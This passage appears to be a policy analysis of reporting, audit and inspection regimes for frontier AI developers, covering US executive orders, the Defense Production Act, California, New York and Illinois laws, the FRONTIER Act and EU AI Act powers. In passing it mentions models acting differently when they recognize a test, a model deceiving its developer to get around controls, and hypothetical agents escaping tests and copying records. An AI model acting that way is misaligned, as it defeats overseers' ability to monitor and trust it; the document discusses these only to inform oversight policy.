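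More reports are useful only if they contain something new. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and less than 1% had caused major harm. Near misses like these can reveal a weakness before it injures anyone, but mandatory systems often overlook them because they concentrate on serious harm. Reports alone cannot show how common a problem is because, as Gailmard and colleagues point out, that also requires knowing how often people use the product. These figures do not directly measure whether protection prevented accidents.

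### The case for punishment

Critics object that people may take less care if reporting a mistake removes the penalty for it, and that victims may lose evidence they need. Fear of enforcement can improve safety. Wei and Heim describe a study of American laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care once they had to report their failures to an enforcer.

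Leniency toward companies also risks collusion. The FAA has long waived fines for airlines that disclose a violation and stop it immediately. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 planes without required checks for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure but let the airline keep flying the planes for days before checking them. Two FAA inspectors reported this to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

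The NASA system avoids much of this problem. Because it excludes accidents and deliberate violations, it rarely deprives a victim of evidence. A pilot also cannot use it to excuse a second violation within five years. Wei and Heim note that systems designed for both learning and punishment are rare, because fines discourage people from volunteering information. A government can run a separate system for each purpose, as in aviation. An AI engineer could report a near miss in confidence to a neutral body, while her company would still have to report serious harm to a regulator that can fine it.

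### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. At Boeing about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. Bad sensor data triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

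Congressional investigators later published a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees doing this work for the FAA reported undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not have replaced so many experts. A 2020 law gave the FAA more say over who does the delegated work, banned interference with the people doing it, and required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information. It also restricted delegation for new and critical features until the FAA reviews the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

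An outside assessor of AI models would be more independent than a Boeing employee, but the developer might still choose and pay the assessor. The regulator therefore needs enough experts of its own to challenge the assessor's conclusions. The developer should also tell the regulator directly about any important change to a model after testing. Otherwise the developer may release a model that differs from the one the assessor approved.

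### What AI regulators could adopt

The table compares the four American regimes.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicines | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the rules? | Crashes in 1935 and 1974 | Three Mile Island, which sped up an existing plan | Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide | Bank failures in the 1930s and 1980s |
| Who examines? | The NTSB after accidents; the FAA routinely | NRC inspectors based at each plant | Visiting FDA inspectors | Bank examiners, on site all year at the largest banks |
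| What must the company open? | Accident sites, aircraft and records | The plant, its records and its activities | Factories and, for prescription drugs, most records | Almost all its business |
| What if it refuses? | Court enforcement or loss of its certificate | Fines or loss of its license | Prosecution and a ban on selling the drugs | Fines or loss of deposit insurance |
| Can anyone use what staff say against them? | Yes, except for protected reports to NASA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

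Some of these rules would work for AI without a licensing system. Congress could protect near-miss reports and privileged papers, and require developers to give complete answers and report dangers within days. Lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime.

Immediate access for inspectors is harder to copy in AI regulation. A nuclear plant accepts resident inspectors as a condition of its license, and would have to close if it lost that license. An AI developer that doesn't need a license could demand a warrant or a chance to object before it opened its internal systems. A regulator could still station staff at a developer that consented.

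The waiver that attracts pilots to NASA's system also depends on licensing, because a pilot has a certificate to lose. An AI engineer, who has no such certificate, is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, so a reporting law would have to protect engineers from both. Wei and Heim add that the AI industry has almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programs, and that competition makes developers reluctant to share what they learn.

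Inspectors also need to know what a safe result looks like. An NRC inspector can compare a pump test with an established limit, and an FDA inspector can check a factory against detailed manufacturing rules. AI has fewer settled standards, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. They consider the top two not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Until those levels are feasible, a regulator should be slow to treat a passed audit as proof of safety, or to shield a developer from liability because it passed one.

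## The first reporting rules for AI developers, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025 the US government, California and New York adopted the first reporting rules for the largest AI developers. The rules relied almost entirely on the companies' own accounts. None of the three governments sent inspectors to check those accounts, as nuclear and banking regulators do. Government scientists did test some models, with the developers' consent.

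### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to describe their training plans, say who held each model's weights and explain how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

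Until the department set its own thresholds, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. Anyone, including an individual, who had a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the government could learn about the hardware before anyone used it to train a large model.

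One weakness of the order was that, until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. The order listed subjects of interest, such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, but a developer that had never tested whether its model could replicate itself had no result to report.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

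Biden demanded this information under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure military supplies. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president require reports from "any person" as needed to administer the Act. The president can also make people keep records, inspect their papers and property, and take their sworn testimony. Courts can enforce his subpoenas, and anyone who willfully disobeys can face a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

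The section also protects the people it covers. A witness who receives a subpoena can bring a lawyer and record her own testimony. Officials must define the purpose of an inquiry beforehand and make sure no other agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government cannot publish its information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

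Section 705 once barred the government from prosecuting a person who claimed the privilege against self-incrimination but was made to testify or produce evidence anyway. Congress removed this immunity in 1970, in the same law that created the narrower immunity the Supreme Court approved in *Kastigar*. An engineer questioned under section 705 can still claim the privilege, unless the Commerce Department gets her immunity under the general procedure for federal agencies. The required-records rule might reduce an individual developer's protection for any test logs the department required her to keep.

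### The survey and the proposed rule

The department never used most of these powers on AI developers. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing such models or planning to. In September it published a proposal in the Federal Register to make the reporting permanent, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

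Under the proposal, a developer would notify the department every quarter of any large training run under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The rule would have applied to individuals as well as companies (Inside Government Contracts, 2024), but an engineer employed by a developer would not have had to file her own report.

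Republican officials and some industry groups doubted that the Act allowed any of this. They argued that its purpose was to increase production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) found both arguments weak, because Section 705 does not require an emergency and safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. The department had already used the section in 2018 to study security spending in the supply chain of a military aircraft.

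They took more seriously the objection that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. The department had mostly used section 705 for one-time industry surveys, including one of the AI sector in 1994. When President George H. W. Bush renewed the Act in 1992, he warned that even collecting industry data in peacetime could "intrude inappropriately" on American businesses.

The wording of section 705 favors the government because it authorizes reports in general, not only surveys. But the information must also help to administer the Defense Production Act, which is harder to show. The department therefore argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would depend on AI models and needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. That argument covers a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, but it would be hard to extend to a chatbot's effect on teenagers, for example.

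No court ruled on the question before President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The department had not finalized its rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

Section 705 survived, as did a 2012 order that delegates the president's power under it to the Commerce Department, so the department could send developers another survey without new legislation. But the Act needs regular renewal. Congress had already extended it from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11, and the president signed the funding law in September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031,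 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

If the Act expires, the government may still be able to demand information for two more years under the terms of section 705. A company could dispute this, because the official code also lists section 705 among the provisions that expire.

### California's SB 53

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but no audits and took effect on January 1, 2026.

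SB 53 uses the same general threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before releasing a new model, developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators.

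The public may never see some of the most capable models, because developers use them internally first. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model or letting someone steal its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent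 that escaped and copied another company's customer records without hurting anyone might not qualify.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Violations include failing to report, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and breaking the developer's own published framework. A false statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith. For the smallest company covered, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

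SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to question engineers, enter a developer's premises or test its models. A developer can redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general could get that version through his general power to subpoena documents and witnesses during an investigation, but someone would first have to give him a reason to investigate.

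That person may well be an employee. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal agency or a manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so a salesperson or an outside contractor would have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also gives whistleblowers no immunity, so prosecutors could use their admissions against them.

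### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill went further than SB 53 and would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, brought most of the text close to SB 53's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

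The California and New York laws now impose much the same duties, including safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, according to the law firm Cooley. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The shorter deadline helps officials warn other companies, but the first report may contain little more than the fact that something went wrong.

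New York's RAISE Act also creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, name a contact and help pay for it. The office can make rules and must publish annual reports, so it may develop more expertise than an emergency agency that receives occasional filings. But the Act does not give the office the access to a company's files and systems that a bank examiner has. The attorney general can sue a developer that files a false report or fails to file one.

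The amended act lacks California's special protection for AI safety staff, although New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to the public.

In both states the duty to report falls on the developer. Neither law requires a named executive to certify that a report is true, and New York's contact person does not become personally responsible for the report's contents. This largely avoids conflict with the privilege against self-incrimination because, as in *Kordel*, the company can choose someone who is not at risk of self-incrimination to write the report. But it also leaves executives without a personal legal reason to check the report before it goes out.

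### Voluntary testing

Officials needed a developer's permission to examine its models themselves. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In August 2024 the American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

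These tests gave the government evidence that no company report could provide, because its own scientists chose the questions and saw the answers. But no statute required developers to take part. A developer could refuse to sign an agreement, withhold a particular model or provide only a version with safeguards. It could also deny testers access to its weights, internal logs and staff, and release the model before testing ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the American agreements did not cover every frontier developer or guarantee that the public would see the results.

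Trump left testing voluntary in an order he signed on June 2, 2026. He asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier outline suggested 90 days, and the final order explicitly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that important models could escape review if their developers decline to take part or if the government defines the covered models too narrowly.

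A developer might still cooperate rather than refuse, partly to avoid a harsher response. The same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### Reporting before inspection

There was a reasonable case for starting with reports. In 2024 the Commerce Department was still trying to learn how many American companies were training frontier models or had the hardware to do so, and good inspection rules would have been hard to write without that information. Reporting also costs less than inspection and avoids disputes over warrants. Once a developer has published a safety framework, its employees can compare it with the company's practices, and California can fine the company for failing to follow it.

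The main criticism is that companies report on themselves. A developer writes the framework by which the state will judge it, so a vague promise is legally safer than a precise one. Its staff also decide whether an event counts as an incident and which results go into a summary. False assurances misled the nuclear regulator at the Davis-Besse plant even though the regulator had inspectors on site, and an AI regulator that sees only summaries is easier to mislead.

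Self-reporting is weakest for models that a developer uses only internally. Customers and independent researchers can test a public model and may notice errors in its safety report, but nobody outside the company can test an unreleased one. California receives only the developer's summary of that model's risks. In 2026, Illinois responded to the general weakness of self-reporting by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028.

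## Mandatory audits in Illinois and Congress, 2026

On July 6, 2026, Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed the first American law requiring AI developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. On July 23, members of Congress introduced a federal bill that would go further. The law firm Cooley sees the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification, because it requires someone other than the developer to check the developer's account of its own safety.

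The White House still preferred voluntary audits. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relied mostly on voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Illinois SB 315

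The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, has the same main thresholds as California's SB 53: 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. From January 1, 2027, developers above both thresholds must file a yearly statement with the state naming their main owners and contacts. From January 1, 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days to hire its first auditor.

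The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the part of the law that covers safety frameworks, risk assessments and false statements. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in another part, so the auditor does not directly check whether the developer reported every incident. The auditor might still notice a missing report, because the framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer has to follow it. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer whose framework promises little could pass the audit.

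The developer must give the auditor all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require her to read everything at its offices and forbid notes or copies. The law does not mention interviews with staff, so an engineer who declines to talk to the auditor breaks no rule, and a developer could argue that it need not make the engineer available. This is a serious weakness, since documents alone seldom show how a safety process works in practice.

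Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask to see the report, the developer can still show them the redacted version. The law also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' notes held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might obtain them some other way, such as by subpoena in an investigation.

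The Illinois General Assembly set the maximum civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Violations include failing to commission an audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. Obstructing an auditor is not on the list, so to penalize it the state would have to argue that an audit without proper access does not meet the law's requirements.

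Employees who speak to the auditor also have weak legal protection. SB 315 protects safety staff who tell the state, a federal authority or a manager about a violation or a serious danger, but it does not mention reports to an auditor. An engineer who knows that her team skipped a required test would be safer if she also told the attorney general.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

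The bill uses the same computing threshold as the Illinois law but has two size categories, both measured over the previous three years. A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because the first category has a low revenue requirement, it includes well-funded laboratories that sell little and would not be covered by the Illinois law.

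A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would make it harder for a developer to protect itself with vague promises. The bill also defines a safety incident more broadly than California or Illinois does, and would include losing control of a model even if nobody got hurt.

Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, and both versions prohibit the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibit payment that depends on the result. But the federal auditor would have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as records.

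The very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally, whereas the annual auditor would check whether the developer kept its promises. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be a hard judgment for a private firm to make, because there is no accepted method for weighing, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a deadly epidemic.

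An IVO would work continuously and report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it plans to correct any problems, and the IVO would have a week to say whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion. If the IVO learned something that undermined an earlier favorable finding, it would have to report that within seven days.

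The Under Secretary could also demand an ad hoc assessment at any time, for instance to repeat a test or examine a model after an incident. This is the closest the bill comes to an inspection power, although the inspectors would still work for a private organization.

If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days before making a full finding, and for renewable 90-day periods after making one. Willfully violating a suspension order could bring up to ten years in prison. This is the bill's only criminal penalty, and it does not apply to refusing to answer an assessor.

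A developer that broke the audit and assessment rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Refusing an IVO access for a year could therefore cost $365 million, more than 100 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
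| What is the main question? | Did the developer follow the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its safeguards good enough? |
| Must it give access to staff? | The law does not mention staff | Yes | Yes |
| How often? | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who can see the full report? | No official automatically | Possibly the Under Secretary | The Under Secretary and the attorney general |
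| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The table entry is "possibly" because two clauses of the bill conflict. One gives officials only a redacted copy of the annual audit report, while the other requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version.

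### What happens to an engineer's answer

An engineer at one of the largest developers might tell an IVO's assessor that she received an alert while an agent was escaping from a test, and that her manager told her to let the test continue. The bill does not require the assessor to warn her that officials may read her answer, and it does not mention a right to bring a lawyer.

The IVO's next report must identify any failure in the developer's safeguards, so it would probably describe the ignored alert. The report doesn't have to name her, but the developer also receives it, and her manager would probably guess that she was the source.

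The assessor's interview notes may matter more than the report. The IVO and the developer must both keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary or the attorney general on request. Neither official would have to suspect a crime or ask a judge. The attorney general heads the Justice Department, and the bill doesn't stop the department from giving the notes to its prosecutors or using them against the engineer.

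The IVO itself could also refer a violation of the assessment rules to the attorney general. State attorneys general who opt in would receive reports and referrals too, so the engineer might have to worry about state charges.

The public would see only a redacted copy of the report, which the developer would publish within 30 days. The developer could leave out personal information, including the engineer's name, though prosecutors could still get the name. The public could not use the federal records law to get the rest.

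### What the bill leaves out

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on self-incrimination. The engineer would keep her constitutional privilege, but it protects her only from compulsion by the government. The bill penalizes a developer that fails to give the IVO access to its personnel, but it does not penalize the engineer for staying silent.

It is unclear when a developer has failed to give access. The developer could argue that it gave access by sending the engineer to the interview, and that she chose not to answer. The IVO could reply that access to a silent witness is useless. Many such disputes would probably end as in *Kordel*, with the company finding someone else to explain what happened. The IVO would also have to report any material limit on its access, so the Under Secretary would learn that something was missing.

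But a developer facing a fine of $1 million a day might threaten to dismiss her if she refused to answer. Prosecutors could not use her answers if a court later attributed the threat to the government, but they could if the court treated it as the company's own decision. She would have to decide whether to speak without knowing which view a court would take.

Congress could remove most of this uncertainty with a clause barring prosecutors from using an employee's answers to an assessor against her, except to prove that she lied. Since the bill leaves her free to refuse to answer, Congress would not generally have to bar evidence that investigators found by following up her answers. The clause would therefore do little to hinder prosecutions, and it would encourage employees to tell assessors more.

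The bill also doesn't mention lawyer-client privilege. A developer could probably withhold a law firm's report on an incident, even though the bill gives an IVO all information "reasonably necessary" for its work. Courts are reluctant to assume that Congress abolished such an old protection without mentioning it, and in *Upjohn* the Supreme Court applied the privilege to a tax summons. Being able to withhold these reports would give developers a reason to have lawyers run every incident review.

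A developer that shared the report might lose the ability to claim privilege against everyone else, as Qwest did. If Congress extended the banking rule on privileged papers to AI, the rule would have to cover papers shared with IVOs as well as with regulators, since IVOs are private organizations.

The bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to issue subpoenas. The office could read an IVO's files and order another assessment, but it could not summon the engineer, an outside contractor or the cloud company that stored the logs. It also could not arrange immunity for the engineer in return for a full explanation, because the federal immunity procedure is open only to agencies that can take sworn testimony.

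The largest gap is former employees. A developer cannot give an IVO access to a former employee, and no one could penalize them for ignoring the IVO's calls. In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom summon a company's former staff during an investigation. The attorney general could fill part of the gap by suing the developer, since court rules let each side question witnesses under oath, but would first need grounds for a lawsuit. The Commerce Department could also try using section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if Congress renews it.

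### Rival bills and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the sponsors split up the draft because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it.

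The June draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws, but with no end date. It would stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as examples of such requirements, so the Illinois audits might never begin.

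The draft also protected whistleblowers, as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* notes, but the FRONTIER Act does not. Obernolte has sponsored a separate whistleblower bill, but its committee had not taken it up by late November. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act alone, an engineer who spoke frankly to an IVO would have no new federal protection against dismissal.

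In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act first and the developer would have to challenge the order afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker. The comparison supports them on both licensing and blocking models, although a developer could fairly reply that a judge is a better safeguard against a politically motivated shutdown. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, and the company said it would rewrite that part because the wording was imprecise.

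Developers have also influenced the state laws that Congress might copy. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Their involvement may explain why the industry has not fought audits harder and why the law gives auditors no express right to interview staff.

The FRONTIER Act is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by the time the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

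The next version may be stricter. On November 19 Trahan outlined changes that would keep state laws where they protect the public better, expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards. She had not published the text by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

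### What an audit needs

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more confidential information and look at the whole organization.

The researchers recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An Illinois audit based only on documents might not exceed level 1, while an IVO with access to staff and systems could plausibly reach level 2. Neither could rule out deliberate deception by the company.

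A recent voluntary review of Anthropic shows how much it matters who can read an auditor's evidence. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

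METR's criticism is good evidence that outside review can correct a company's account, even when the review is voluntary. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason, which may well be sincere, was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of its basis, and they cannot tell whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to.

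The Illinois law would not solve this problem. A developer could probably justify similar redactions as trade secrets, and state officials would also receive the redacted version. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary and the attorney general could read an IVO's full report and its supporting material. If either thought the developer had hidden too much from the public, the Under Secretary would review the redactions within 30 days. That is a substantial improvement, because someone outside the company would check the redactions.

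### Private auditors or government examiners

Supporters of private auditors argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, wants competing organizations to improve their own testing methods while the government revokes the licenses of those whose work proves inadequate. Private bodies can also usually hire specialists faster than governments and pay them more.

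The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs less accountable than Fathom's chief executive suggests in saying that such verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Victims of an AI catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, not carelessness, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The main threat to a bad IVO would be losing its license. It could often avoid even that by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable problem in their reports.

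It is also hard for an IVO to stay independent of a developer that chooses and pays it. Only a handful of companies would count as very large, so losing one client could ruin an IVO. The bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry, and requires Congress's auditors to study the market every year. Having the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer would be safer, but it would also strengthen an engineer's argument that the IVO was acting for the government.

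Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, prefers government examiners, arguing that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models for 30 days before release, or 60 if the agency needs longer. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

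His argument is strong for weapons and hacking, where the most useful tests may depend on classified information. It is weaker for a company's internal controls, since an NSA review of a finished model would not show whether managers ignore alerts. Government examiners can also lose independence, because an administration that wants American companies to win a race with China may not want its examiners to find reasons for delay.

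Some opponents of regulation reject both approaches. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that might slow the industry. A more careful objection is that auditors have few settled standards to apply, so mandatory audits could be expensive and give the public false confidence. But much of an auditor's work does not depend on unsolved science, such as checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether anyone read the alerts and whether its public report matches its files.

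Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models grow more powerful. If she is right, waiting for better audit methods could leave auditors even less able to assess the models.

For now, using private auditors is probably the quickest way to start, provided the government can check their work. The FRONTIER Act makes a good beginning by letting the Under Secretary read an IVO's evidence and order another assessment. But if the engineer who ignored the alert had told the IVO nothing, the Under Secretary would have no power to question her directly.

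## The European Commission's powers over AI models since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to question frontier developers directly and test their models without relying on a private assessor. Until then, it depended on the companies' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given it access to its model Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

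The Commission's AI Office exercises these powers under the EU's AI Act. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation about it. If the model is capable enough to pose "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control, the developer must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

### Requests for information

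The Commission normally starts a case by requesting information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets it ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission has to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The duty to reply falls on the company, not on individual engineers. The company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for any mistakes.

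The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers when talks are not enough. The distinction between the two is slightly unclear. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports that the first formal requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company can decline to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, meaning a product such as a chatbot. Article 91, which covers requests about models, has no such option, and the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply.

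A developer should therefore treat even a "simple" request about a model as binding, and object before replying if a question demands an admission.

### Testing the model

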